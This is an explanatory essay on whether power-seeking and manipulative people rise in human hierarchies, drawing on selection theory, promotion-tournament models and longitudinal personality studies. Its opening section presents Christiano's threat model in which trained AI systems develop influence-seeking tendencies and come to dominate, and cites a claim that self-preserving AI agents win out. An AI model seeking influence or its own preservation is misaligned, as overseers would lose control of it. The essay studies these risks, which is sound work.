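# Do Power-Seekers Rise in Human Organizations, and What Does That Say About Trained AI?

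## The claim that influence-seekers win, and what would count as evidence

An influence-seeking pattern is a person, group, rule or learned tendency that acts to keep and enlarge its own influence. The idea comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on the risks of artificial intelligence by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples. He argued that once such patterns appear, they tend to gain influence, and so they can come to dominate a large complex system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Christiano was thinking of machine learning, in which an automatic process generates a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. Two of his three examples are human, though, and they reflect much older, testable suspicions that ambitious and manipulative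 people rise in hierarchies, that government bureaus expand, and that a few insiders end up running even democratic organizations.

Christiano used "influence" to mean more than persuasion. When a news article took him to be describing machines that are good at persuading people, another researcher, Carl Shulman, objected in the comments under the post. Shulman wrote that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favours them wherever nobody weeds them out. Christiano agreed and named control of the military as a central example of influence. Elsewhere in the comments, he said he worried mainly about this kind of selection inside a process, and less about a machine that receives a goal and works out that influence would help to reach it.

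The claim is hard to refute for any single organization, because a defender can credit competition or suppression whenever influence-seekers don't end up in charge. Tobias Baumann raised a related objection in the comments: people and companies seek influence all the time, and others can usually keep them in check to some degree. Christiano thought suppression works only while the suppressors can outthink the influence-seekers. Competition is also an odd check to list, because Christiano's post likens machine learning to competitive economies and natural ecosystems as places where greedy patterns arise. Presumably competition both produces influence-seekers and stops any one of them from taking everything. The useful questions are how large an advantage an influence-seeker has in an ordinary organization and how often ordinary checks cancel it.

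Whether influence-seekers win may depend on whether they are individuals, groups or whole organizations. The claim is true of individuals if people who want power, or who will manipulate others to gain it, get higher posts more often than their colleagues. It is true of groups if a leadership group or a faction (a lasting group whose members help one another gain posts and influence) can entrench itself. Robert Michels's iron law of oligarchy, the thesis that a small leadership group comes to rule every large organization, is a claim of this kind. The claim about influence-seekers is true of whole organizations if bureaus that push for money and staff grow and outlast the rest.

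### What selection requires

Selection here means a process that keeps or promotes some candidates over others, so that their traits become more common among those with influence. The standard account comes from biology, where Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could be cultural rather than genetic, and that resources need not be scarce.

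In an organization, the conditions are that candidates differ, that a rule (written or not) favours some of them, and that traits last from one round of promotion to the next. Managers do not pass on traits by reproducing, so the last condition has to be met in another way. A manager who flattered her way to one promotion must still be a flatterer when the next one comes up, or must pick successors like herself. If conduct at work depended wholly on a person's post, promotion could not concentrate a trait at the top.

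These conditions are easy to meet, and they don't determine which trait spreads. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems, car designs and AI agents. According to the paper, fairer and more efficient legal systems tend to survive, reliable or economical cars sell more, and accurate, cheap or self-preserving AI agents have an edge. Of these traits, only self-preservation looks anything like influence-seeking.

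An advantage also doesn't always lead to dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations in which each type spreads only while it is rare, so that the mix settles at some stable share. Manipulation could work like that, succeeding among trusting colleagues and failing among other manipulators. Selection at one level can also undo selection at another. In Lewontin's example, the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Similarly, a bully could win every promotion and ruin the firm. *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research as showing that such people, once in power, ultimately lead their organizations to fail.

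Biologists have a formula, the Price equation, that keeps the parts of the process separate. With promotions in place of offspring it reads

$$\bar z_{\text{top}} - \bar z_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \overline{\Delta z}$$

Here $z$ is a person's score on some trait before the promotions, and $w$ is 1 for those who get a post and 0 for everyone else, so $\bar w$ is the share of the pool that is promoted. The left side is the difference in average score between the people at the top now and the pool they came from. The covariance term is positive when people who score high on the trait win posts more often. The last term, $\overline{\Delta z}$, is the average change in the trait among the winners after they take office.

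### One firm, four histories

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, 200 of them ruthless, and promotes ten to director. Some years later, four of the ten directors are ruthless, compared with about one in five of everyone else. The obvious explanation is that the firm rewards ruthlessness, and it may. Perhaps the board considered all 1,000, liked people who undercut their colleagues, and chose four of the 200 ruthless staff and six of the other 800.

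But the board may not have favoured ruthless people. Suppose 80 of the ruthless staff applied and only 120 of the rest, and the board chose ten applicants by lot. On average, that also gives four ruthless directors and six others. This is self-selection, where the difference arises because certain people choose to compete. Or suppose the board drew lots among the entire staff and got two ruthless directors and eight others, two of whom then became ruthless in the job. This is a role effect, a change in behaviour that comes from holding power. The result could also be due to chance. Drawing ten of the staff at random yields two ruthless directors on average, but four or more about one time in eight.

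All four histories leave the visitor with the same snapshot. They differ in things the visitor did not see:

| History | Ruthless among the ten before promotion | Success rate, ruthless and other candidates | Ruthless directors in a typical firm with the same history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board favours the ruthless | 4 | 2% and 0.75% | 4 |
| Self-selection | 4 | 5% and 5% | 4 |
| Role effect | 2 | 1% and 1% | 4 |
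| Chance | 4 | 2% and 0.75% | 2 |

If we count a ruthless person as 1 and anyone else as 0, the gap in the Price equation is 0.2 (0.4 minus 0.2) in all four cases. The whole gap is in the last term for the role effect and in the covariance for the other three. We can't tell from the covariance alone whether the cause was a biased board, eager applicants or luck. Some philosophers distinguish selection from luck by calling it a "discriminate" sampling process, meaning that the trait itself has to make the difference to who gets through.

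People who want influence may end up with more of it simply because they keep applying for positions. This self-selection competes with the idea that organizations reward ruthlessness, but it counts much less against Christiano's claim because it is roughly what he predicted.

Researchers who study real organizations disagree about which history is the usual one. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive's bad behaviour may be a product of the post. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, argue nearly the reverse, that the link between power and dishonesty may come from self-selection rather than from power itself. (They use "self-selection" loosely, for people who seek power and also for people who attain it.) Chance may also play a part. Auvinen, Huhtala and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers or Drifters?*, collected the reasons that 1,031 leaders gave for holding their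 posts. They found 26 themes, and sorted the reasons by whether the leader's own agency was behind them. As the word "drifters" suggests, some people at the top did not set out to get there. But these reasons are self-reported, and a leader who schemed for a post has a motive to say that it came by chance.

### Telling the histories apart

A survey that measures personality and rank at the same time is a larger version of the visitor's snapshot. *Are Managers More Machiavellian than Other Employees?* (Baktash and Jirjahn, 2023) begins with a large representative German survey in which managers scored, on average, 14.5 percent higher than other employees on a measure of manipulativeness. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap in such a sample, but the other three histories remain possible.

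To rule out a role effect, researchers have to measure the trait before people gain power. Anderson and colleagues did this with students, then assessed their power at work about 14 years later. They say an ideal study would also cover a wide range of organizations and industries, have a sample large enough to detect modest effects, and measure what people do at work to explain any link between the trait and power. Baktash and Jirjahn used a shorter interval, with survey waves from 2016, 2018 and 2020. They could test whether a high score predicted becoming a manager within two years, and separately whether being a manager predicted a change in the score.

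An experiment can better isolate the effect of the role. In one of Kim and Guinote's studies, students filled in a personality questionnaire and came to the laboratory a week later, where each became either the manager of an imaginary art gallery or an assistant. The researchers told them that the questionnaire had decided the roles, but had actually assigned the roles at random. Any average difference between managers and assistants afterwards must therefore come from the role. However, an hour managing an imaginary gallery may have few of the effects of ten years running a ministry.

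Neither design can distinguish a biased board from eager applicants. That requires knowing who competed and lost, which a study that records only people's later rank cannot show. The strongest design would measure everyone before the contest, record who enters and who wins, and measure everyone again some years later, in many organizations at once. Similarly, a record of the agencies that exist today shows which ones grew, but it cannot show that growing helped them survive unless it also includes the agencies that governments closed.

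### Wanting power, manipulating people, being good at the job

"Ruthless" was a convenient word for the invented firm, but it covers several traits that psychologists measure separately. Writers often cite a study of one trait as evidence about another.

Wanting power is the trait closest to Christiano's definition. Psychologists call it the power motive, the tendency to enjoy having influence over other people and to dislike their influence over oneself. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reviews research that ties the motive to aggressiveness and autocratic decisions, but reports that arousing it can also make people more generous when they divide money, an effect that depended on social presence.

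Manipulativeness is associated with the dark triad, a group of three related personality traits. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating disposition to manipulate others for personal gain. Narcissism involves vanity, a sense of superiority and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves impulsiveness, callousness and a lack of remorse. The psychologists Paulhus and Williams grouped them because all three involve "self-promotion, emotional coldness, duplicity, and aggressiveness", as quoted in *The Dark Side of High-Fliers*. The three traits may affect careers differently. Baktash and Jirjahn stress that Machiavellians plan ahead and behave well when it benefits them, while people high in the other two traits act on impulse and hide their misconduct badly. A single "dark" score could therefore average a trait that helps a career with others that hurt it.

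The measures also cover less than their names suggest. Baktash and Jirjahn's Machiavellianism score averages three answers, each on a five-point scale, about whether the respondent manipulates others, has lied or deceived, and has used flattery to get their way. None of the three questions is about wanting a higher post.

Disagreeableness comes from a different tradition, the Big Five, which describes personality in terms of extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and agreeableness. It is the low end of agreeableness, and it shows in quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish conduct. Its effect on promotion is not obvious. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* notes that agreeable employees get along with others, which suits them to leading a team, but may be too trusting and too uncompetitive to get ahead. Disagreeableness is also a poor proxy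 for Machiavellianism. In the German data, which include both, Machiavellianism correlates at around 0.5 with the other dark traits and much more weakly with each of the Big Five. An earlier large study by Lindley had to build its Machiavellianism measure from Big Five answers because it had nothing more direct.

"Dominance" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. Evolutionary theorists use it to mean gaining rank through intimidation. Anderson and colleagues point out that personality researchers have used it to mean being assertive and self-assured. Assertiveness is part of extraversion, along with sociability and energy, so a finding that assertive people rise is not evidence that bullies do. Anderson and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of workplace behaviour: intimidating people, building alliances with the influential, helping colleagues, and being good at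 the job. Kim and Guinote similarly distinguish dominance, which they define as forceful and coercive behaviour, from prestige, the respect that people earn through competence.

Researchers also define winning differently. Many psychologists study leadership emergence, which means being seen as a leader or obtaining a leading post, whether or not the person leads well. A student whose classmates see her as the leader of a discussion group has emerged in this sense, even though she controls nothing. Anderson and colleagues define power as the capacity to influence others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them, which is closer to what Christiano meant. They also distinguish power from career success, since a lawyer can earn a high salary in a prestigious profession and have little say in her own firm.

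## Models of promotion: when a contest for posts favours the power-seeking

A board may fill its posts by rules that give ruthless candidates an edge, even if it never set out to reward ruthlessness. Economists study such rules with models of promotion tournaments, in which the higher post goes to whoever ranks first, whatever the margin. These models can show what a firm would have to be like to favour power-seekers, but not how many real firms do.

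### Prizes by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, set out the standard model of promotion contests, partly to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple the day she becomes president, without a matching rise in her skills. They argue that the president's salary is a prize, which makes everyone below the president work harder for years in the hope of winning it.

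In the model, two workers each choose how much skill $\mu$ to acquire, at a cost $C(\mu)$ that rises more and more steeply. A worker's output is her skill plus luck. The firm pays $W_1$ to whoever produces more and $W_2$ to the other, and it fixes both sums in advance. A little more skill raises a worker's chance of winning, and that gain is worth more to her when the gap between the prizes is larger. She stops where the cost of the next unit of skill equals what it adds to her expected winnings. For two identical workers, that gives

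$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

where $g(0)$ is the amount by which one extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning when the two are level.

Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units of output for each worker. Then $g(0)$ is about 0.028, so one more unit of skill adds 2.8 percentage points to the chance of winning. If the prize gap is \$100,000, that increase is worth about \$2,800, and a worker keeps improving until the next unit of skill would cost her \$2,800. If the gap is \$200,000, she keeps improving until the next unit would cost \$5,600. Raising both prizes by the same amount does not change workers' effort, though it may draw more people into the contest. When luck matters more, each unit of skill adds less to the chance of winning, and the firm needs a larger gap to get the same effort.

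Firms can't keep widening the pay gap between winners and losers, because workers who wear themselves out for a huge prize will leave for a rival that offers a smaller one. Lazear and Rosen proved that if workers don't mind risk, the gap that results from this competition produces the same effort as paying people for each unit they make. A firm might still prefer a contest because ranking people often costs less than measuring their output. Salesmen, whose sales are easy to count, typically earn piece rates, while executives compete for posts. Ranking also cancels out luck that affects all contestants equally, such as a bad year for the firm.

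Nothing in this basic model favours power-seekers. The two contestants are identical, so they make the same choice and each has an even chance of winning. Now suppose one of them enjoys power so much that winning is worth \$50,000 to him on top of the pay. He behaves as if the pay gap were \$150,000 rather than \$100,000, so he acquires more skill than his rival and wins more than half the time. So far this does the firm no harm, because his ambition has made him better at the job. But he also has a stronger incentive to do anything else that would improve his chance of winning.

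### Hawks and doves

In a contest, taking one unit off a rival's output helps you as much as adding one to your own. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this to defend the common view among personnel managers that fairly equal pay reduces conflict between workers. He argued that when rewards depend on comparisons, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. Some compression of pay is therefore efficient among people who compete with each other, even though it may annoy the best workers.

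The problem is worse if workers differ in temperament. Lazear's "hawks" are aggressive and uncooperative, and his "doves" are not. Take a hawk and a dove who are equally good at their jobs, with luck as in the example above. Each further unit of sabotage costs the hawk \$265 more than the last, in trouble, risk and bad conscience, and costs the dove \$530 more. Each of them sabotages until the next unit isn't worth it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

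| Pay gap | Chance that the hawk beats the dove | Value to each of one more unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| \$50,000 | 57% | \$1,390 |
| \$100,000 | 64% | \$2,650 |
| \$200,000 | 73% | \$4,650 |

The hawk and the dove work equally hard in every row, because an extra unit of output is worth the same to both. The hawk wins more often only because he does twice as much damage as the dove. Halving the pay gap from \$100,000 to \$50,000 removes about half his advantage, but it also removes almost half the incentive to work, which is why Lazear's argument supports narrowing the gap somewhat but not equal pay.

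The firm could instead keep the two types apart. If hawks compete only with hawks and doves only with doves, no hawk wins at a dove's expense, and the firm can safely offer the doves a larger pay gap. But the firm must know who the hawks are, and they have no reason to tell it. Lazear and Rosen found a similar problem with ability: less able workers prefer to enter contests meant for able ones, where the pay is better, so firms must rely on credentials and past performance to keep them out. A hawk would presumably like to work among doves for much the same reason. Separation also fails at the top, because somebody eventually has to run both the hawks' division and the doves'.

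Smaller pay gaps discourage a hawk who wants money, but they do little to deter a candidate who wants the post for the power it gives. The \$50,000 of satisfaction in the earlier example stays the same when the pay gap shrinks. If a firm paid its president no more than its vice-presidents, the people competing for the job might mainly be those who like being in charge.

Sabotage is also usually worth less when there are more contestants. If there are only two, the saboteur gets the whole benefit of the damage, but if there are ten, bringing down one colleague also helps the other eight. The exception is a contest with a clear favourite, whom everyone else has a reason to attack. Sabotage there can keep the ablest person out of the post without giving it to the most ruthless one.

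### Gamblers and the overconfident

A contestant can also improve her chances by taking risks. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) dropped effort from the model and let contestants choose only between a safe course and a gamble that ends in either an outstanding result or a disaster. In one example, half the contestants are able. If everyone plays safe, an able contestant always beats a less able one. A gamble succeeds one time in four for an able contestant and one time in five for a less able one.

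With two contestants, a less able one who plays safe wins only if her opponent is also less able and the tie goes her way, which happens 25 percent of the time. Gambling would give her a 20 percent chance, so she plays safe, and the winner is able 75 percent of the time. If a third person joins and everyone still plays safe, a less able contestant's chance falls to about 8 percent, so gambling becomes her better choice. With an unlimited number of contestants, everyone gambles and the winner is always someone whose gamble succeeded. The chance that this person is able is only about 56 percent, compared with 50 percent if the winner were chosen at random.

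Hvide and Kristiansen also show that a better pool of candidates can make an able winner slightly less likely. In the two-person contest, raising the share of able contestants from 50 to 60 percent lowers the chance that an able one wins from 75 to 74.4 percent, because the less able start to gamble. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, similarly conclude that fiercer contests for grades, promotions and job assignments encourage risk-taking, which weakens the link between ability and success. Christiano named competition as one of the things that can hold influence-seekers back. Competition between organizations may do that, but more competition between candidates for a post does not reliably put better people in it.

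Power-seekers gain from this kind of contest only if they are readier to gamble than their rivals. In Hvide and Kristiansen's model, contestants give up nothing by gambling and the size of the prize has no effect, so wanting the post more than others do gives no advantage. Luck also weakens the effect of every trait, including a talent for sabotage. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) allows for different attitudes to risk in a two-player contest. If the prize is large enough, a less able player who is less afraid of risk can do as well as or better than an abler but more cautious opponent, and a laboratory experiment confirmed that boldness can make up for a lack of ability. Hvide and Kristiansen cite a similar result from an evolutionary model by Dekel and Scotchmer, in which a taste for risk tends to spread if a contest decides who has offspring and children inherit their parents'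 attitude to risk.

These models don't show whether bold people also tend to seek power. Among the dark traits, impulsive risk-taking fits psychopathy better than Machiavellianism, since Machiavellians plan ahead. A contest that favours risk-takers could therefore put Machiavellians at a disadvantage.

Overconfident people may take big risks without knowing it. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, by Goel and Thakor (2008), models how boards choose chief executives. In the model, an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to get the top job, even though he sometimes makes investments that destroy value and the board is trying to maximize the firm's value. A manager who underestimates the risk of his projects will take on riskier ones, and the best record among many candidates often belongs to someone who took big risks and was lucky. The board can benefit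 from choosing an overconfident manager, because some overconfidence makes a cautious chief executive more valuable, but it dismisses chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid. Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, measured senior executives' confidence from their stock options and found that the overconfident ones were more likely to become chief executive.

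Overconfidence can also make people play safe. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025) models players who overrate their own ability. Two rational players both choose high risk, which makes effort matter less and lets them both work less. Two overconfident players each think they are the favourite, so each sees little to gain from adding luck to the contest. A candidate who underrates the dangers of a project therefore gambles more, while one who thinks he is better than his rivals may gamble less.

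### How a small edge compounds

The models so far describe a single contest, but it takes several promotions to reach the top of a large organization. Suppose power-seekers are 10 percent of entrants, so that the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 9. Let $w$ be the promotion rate of power-seekers divided by that of everyone else. If 6 percent of power-seekers and 4 percent of the others win promotion, $w$ is 1.5. Each round multiplies the odds by $w$, so after $n$ rounds

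$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = w^n \cdot \frac{1}{9}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of power-seekers among those who remain.

| $w$ | After one promotion | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 27% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 7% | 6% |

If $w$ is 1.2, the power-seekers' advantage would be hard to notice in one round of promotions, but it more than doubles their share at the top. The hawk who beats a dove 64 percent of the time has a $w$ of just under 1.3 when the firm pairs its staff at random and hawks are scarce. If hawks started as 10 percent of the staff, they would be 28 percent of the survivors after five such contests. Because $w$ is calculated across everyone at a level, including those who never apply, it reflects self-selection as well as favouritism.

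Whether power-seekers gain share depends on whether $w$ is above or below 1, and on whether it stays there. If $w$ is 1.5 for three promotions and 0.6 for the next two, their share ends up at 12 percent, about where it began. A study of only the first three promotions would have found it rising fast.

$w$ probably changes with seniority. A junior employee's work may be easy to count, while a division head's results depend on the market, her predecessor and hundreds of other people, which leaves more room for politics. That would raise $w$ at higher levels. On the other hand, Lazear and Rosen suggest that a series of elimination contests may be a cheap way to find the ablest person, because winners are on average better than losers. Candidates who got through the early rounds without scheming would then be unusually good at the job, and hard for a schemer to beat. The schemer would also have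 accumulated enemies by then.

Even whether a contest favours or penalises a trait can depend on how the other candidates behave. Hvide and Kristiansen describe two models by Joseph Harrington in which the best performers move up a hierarchy. When everyone follows a simple fixed rule, the people who reach the top are those who don't respond to changes in their surroundings, but this result can reverse when people choose their behaviour strategically. Similarly, a manipulator might do well only while his colleagues fail to adapt.

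### Immoral mazes

The best-known argument that $w$ stays well above 1 in large organizations comes from a series of essays by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which build on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's book about American corporate managers. *Mazes Sequence Summary* describes middle management as a contest in which far too many people seek too few promotions. Mowshowitz argues that above a certain level, everyone assumes the candidates are equally good at managing, so promotions go to those who will give up the most to get ahead, including time for family, religion or hobbies.

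So far this is a promotion tournament with a very large prize gap and little variation in perceived ability. Mowshowitz adds that managers choose their allies by this standard too. They drop anyone who cares about something besides advancement, because that person might get distracted and so makes a poor ally. They come to regard devotion to the contest as a virtue, reward it in others and punish its absence. The advantage of being such a manager therefore grows as they become more common, which in the model means that $w$ rises with the share of power-seekers. The manipulator described earlier, by contrast, thrives only among trusting colleagues.

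If Mowshowitz is right about this, small differences in the initial share of power-seekers could lead to large differences later. Suppose $w$ is 0.9 at any level where power-seekers are fewer than a quarter of the candidates and 1.3 at other levels. A firm whose entrants are 20 percent power-seekers will have 13 percent after five promotions, while a firm that starts with 30 percent will have 61 percent. In line with this, Mowshowitz recommends keeping levels of hierarchy few, giving people a personal stake in the results of their work, and removing anyone who makes the organization more like a maze, however painful that is.

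In Mowshowitz's account, layers of management add rounds to the contest and also make ability hard to check, because a middle manager deals mostly with other managers, far from anything the firm makes or sells. The argument requires that managers have a lot to lose by leaving. According to Mowshowitz, they stay because their connections, status and much of what they know would be worthless elsewhere. It also requires a large supply of people who will sacrifice everything else to rise. That is a lot to assume about a company with tens of thousands of managers, many of whom probably don't want to make that sacrifice.

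The maze argument also combines selection with a role effect. Mowshowitz says managers change themselves to fit the contest and learn to see it as good in itself. If they all changed equally, the top would fill with people devoted to advancement even if $w$ were exactly 1.

Several things might keep $w$ down. Colleagues can retaliate, and a manager who has betrayed one ally will find it harder to recruit the next. People's reputations may also follow them from job to job. These checks depend on others learning who did what, so they work badly when managers change posts every year or two and leave their mistakes to a successor.

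Firms also compete with each other. *Corporate governance meritocracy and careers* models owners who may pass over competent managers to hold on to power. Investors foresee the lost profit and offer these firms worse terms, while skilled workers prefer to apply to firms that promote on merit. Better rules of corporate governance, which limit what owners can gain from control, increase the share of firms that promote on merit. Mowshowitz agrees that mazes decay and that new organizations replace them, but argues that bailouts and regulation now slow or prevent this. Even without bailouts, a large company can take longer to decline than a manager takes to climb through it, so competition could harm the company without ever affecting the managers who made it a maze.

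Hiring from outside weakens the incentive for sabotage, because a manager who has ruined all his colleagues' chances may still lose to an outsider. It also interrupts the compounding effect of successive promotions within the firm, since the outsider has not come up through them. But she has won contests elsewhere, and if most large firms reward the same behaviour, she probably brings the same habits. A board also knows less about her than about its own staff, which makes it easier for an outside candidate to hide something damaging.

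### When the power-seeker loses

In the same models, $w$ falls to 1 or below in some conditions. The simplest is when everyone can see each person's output. Salesmen on piece rates gain nothing when a colleague's sales collapse. Lazear and Rosen point out that a firm can also get the right amount of effort by rewarding anyone who beats a fixed standard, which also leaves no reason to sabotage a colleague. This solves the problem for pay but only partly for power, because a firm can give a bonus to everyone who meets the standard but has a limited number of senior posts.

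Good records also help only if the people who decide on promotions use them. *Biased Promotions* (2026) cites a study by Benson, Li and Shue of employees on management tracks. The study found that women had better records than men before promotion, but men were promoted more often because of subjective ratings of their "potential". If impressions of potential can outweigh records, candidates who are good at making impressions can gain an advantage.

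Repeated dealings can reverse the sign of $w$. Lazear and Rosen's contestants meet once and never communicate, so nobody can take revenge or build up trust. With a \$100,000 gap, the hawk's sabotage raises his chance of winning from 36 to 64 percent. Suppose his colleagues have a two-in-three chance of finding out, and if they do, his chance of winning the next contest drops by 50 points. If the two contests matter equally to him, he expects to gain 28 points and lose about 33, so he does better not to sabotage. The calculation changes if winning puts him in charge of the people he harmed, because they may then be unable to retaliate. Communication also has a drawback, because colleagues who can agree not to undermine each other can also agree to share out the posts among themselves, as factions do.

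Votes by subordinates would give those colleagues a say again. A board sees a candidate's results and how he treats the board, while the people below him know whether he takes credit for their work or blames them for his mistakes. If enough of them vote on what they know, every act of sabotage loses him support, and $w$ drops below 1. Voting may still not be enough, because subordinates may know too little, a skilled flatterer can flatter them as well as his superiors, and Michels drew his iron law from organizations whose members elected their leaders.

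## Studies that follow people through their careers

Researchers can test whether $w$ is above 1 for power-seekers in real organizations by measuring people's personalities early and seeing how far they rise. Because the trait comes before the post, it can't be a role effect, but a hidden cause such as a privileged upbringing could still lead to both.

### Disagreeable graduates

Anderson and colleagues tracked down people who had filled in Big Five personality questionnaires for course credit at American universities at least ten years earlier (14 on average). They ran two studies and registered the analysis plan for each in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result later. In the first, 457 alumni rated their influence over decisions and control over subordinates, and reported their rank in their organization's hierarchy. In the second, 214 other alumni answered similar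 questions, and 540 of their coworkers rated them too.

Disagreeable students did not end up with significantly more or less power than other students. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on disagreeableness had, on average, 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 more in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. For extraversion, the figures were 0.252 and 0.24. Moderately disagreeable people did not gain more power than people at either extreme. In the first study, good university grades did not predict power either.

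The two studies detected no effect of disagreeableness on power, but they rule out only a large advantage for disagreeable people, not a modest one. Averaging their estimates, with more weight on the larger study, gives an effect of about 0.04, with a 95 percent range from −0.04 to 0.11. If traits and power follow bell curves, an effect of 0.04 would make the most disagreeable fifth of people about 12 percent likelier than everyone else to reach the top tenth in power, and an effect of 0.11 would make them about 40 percent likelier. The most extraverted fifth would be about twice as likely as everyone else. Small advantages also compound, so being 12 percent likelier to win each of three promotions would make someone about 40 percent likelier to win all three.

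The effect of disagreeableness on power did not differ significantly with how aggressive, harsh, suspicious and selfish participants rated their organization's culture. In the first study, the estimated effect was about 0.12 in workplaces one standard deviation more combative than average and zero in workplaces one standard deviation less combative. But the margin of error for that difference includes zero, and the second study found a smaller difference. People in combative workplaces reported less power overall.

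Anderson and colleagues explain the missing effect of disagreeableness on power as two effects that cancel out. In the second study, people who had been disagreeable as students intimidated their colleagues more (a correlation of 0.22) and were less generous and helpful (−0.23). Both intimidation and generosity were associated with more power. When the researchers split the effect of disagreeableness into these two routes, intimidation added 0.114 and the lack of generosity subtracted 0.156. Extraverts did more of everything associated with power, including building alliances with influential people, the behavior most strongly linked to it.

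These figures also imply that intimidation helps people gain power more than its simple correlation with power, 0.21, would suggest. Dividing 0.114 by 0.22 gives a link of about 0.5 between intimidation and power among people who are equally generous. The simple correlation is lower because most intimidating people are not generous, which reduces their power. Someone who could frighten rivals and still be kind to useful colleagues would gain power through intimidation without losing it by being ungenerous.

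This part of the study, however, can't show whether the behaviour came before the power, because coworkers rated both in the same year. Powerful people may have had more chances to intimidate others and more favours to hand out. The participants also chose which coworkers would rate them.

The response rate is also a concern. In the first study, 32.5 percent of the people the researchers managed to email completed the survey. Those who replied had the same personality scores as those who didn't, which rules out the simplest kind of bias. But the result would still be wrong if the ruthless people who had risen furthest were the least willing to answer. The second study has no meaningful response rate, because many of its 3,187 email addresses were out of date and the researchers stopped once they had enough replies.

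If the result is right, it is only partly reassuring. Disagreeable people did not rise faster than others, but their organizations did not hold them back either. Anderson and colleagues point out that a hierarchy that put the most useful people in charge would have kept disagreeable people near the bottom.

### Manipulative employees

Baktash and Jirjahn found that manipulative people have an advantage. They used 8,587 survey records from 4,631 German employees over the age of 25, and about 4.2 percent of the records came from managers. Scoring one point higher on the five-point Machiavellianism scale went with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of being a manager, an increase of almost a third. Most people score near the bottom of the scale, so a whole point is a big difference. Scoring one standard deviation higher went with an increase of about a fifth.

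This estimate compares people of the same age, sex, education, region, migration background and family situation. It also controls for psychopathy and two kinds of narcissism, "admiration" (wanting to impress people) and "rivalry" (wanting one's rivals to fail). Adding the Big Five traits, which were available for about half the records, reduces the effect only to 1.0 percentage point. The top quarter on Machiavellianism were more likely to be managers than the middle half, so there was no sign that extreme manipulators overreach.

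Among employees who were not yet managers, about 1 percent became managers within two years, and an extra point of Machiavellianism raised that chance by half a percentage point, a relative increase of 50 percent. This finding bears most directly on selection, but it is based on only about 41 people who became managers, some of whom may have done so by changing firms.

Being a manager did not detectably make people more manipulative. Over two years, managers' manipulativeness scores rose by 0.036 points more than those of comparable employees, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The gap between managers and other employees is 0.25 points, so if the true difference were near the top of that range, it could produce the whole gap within four years. The test would also miss someone who became manipulative in her first months as a manager and stayed that way. Being a manager may therefore explain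 some of the gap, but it cannot explain why manipulative people were more likely to become managers.

Baktash and Jirjahn also tried to account for hidden causes, such as a family background that encourages both manipulation and ambition. They used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by shifting the trait. Their instrument was the death of a partner, child, parent or sibling during the survey year, which they expected to remind people of their moral values. Bereaved employees scored about 0.1 points lower on Machiavellianism. If bereavement affects careers only through that change, any shortage of managers among the bereaved must result from their lower scores.

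The resulting estimate is too large to believe. An extra point of Machiavellianism raises the chance of being a manager by 20 or 27 percentage points, depending on the version of the model, compared with 1.3 before. The larger figure implies that people who had just lost a relative were about 2 percentage points less likely to be managers, a gap equal to nearly half the usual share. It is very unlikely that they lost their posts within a year because they had become slightly less manipulative. Grief may have led some of them to step down, or the gap may be due to chance.

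The instrument is also weak. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the trait, is 6.99, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Baktash and Jirjahn say that such exercises are largely exploratory. The two-year follow-up is much better evidence.

### Why the two results differ

The results probably differ because the two teams measured different traits. In Baktash and Jirjahn's German data, managers scored a third of a standard deviation higher than everyone else on Machiavellianism but were about as agreeable (3.27 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), so these data also show no advantage for disagreeable people. A manipulator who flatters the boss and helps the right colleagues keeps their goodwill, at least until they find him out, while a quarrelsome person loses goodwill whenever he intimidates someone. However, Anderson and colleagues also tested the narrower components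 of disagreeableness one at a time, and none predicted power.

Controlling for the other dark traits makes this difference clearer. People high in narcissistic rivalry were less likely to be managers, by about 1 percentage point for each point on the scale. A disagreeableness score combines this open hostility with quieter kinds of selfishness, while Baktash and Jirjahn's estimate separates Machiavellianism from it. Managers in the German data were more Machiavellian on average even without the extra controls, so the controls did not create that result.

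The outcomes, power and holding a managerial job, are different too. An engineer whose opinion decides every design may not be a manager, and the manager of a small branch may have little power. Machiavellians care about money and status, so some may go into management without gaining more influence than their peers. A study of power within firms would largely miss this kind of self-selection.

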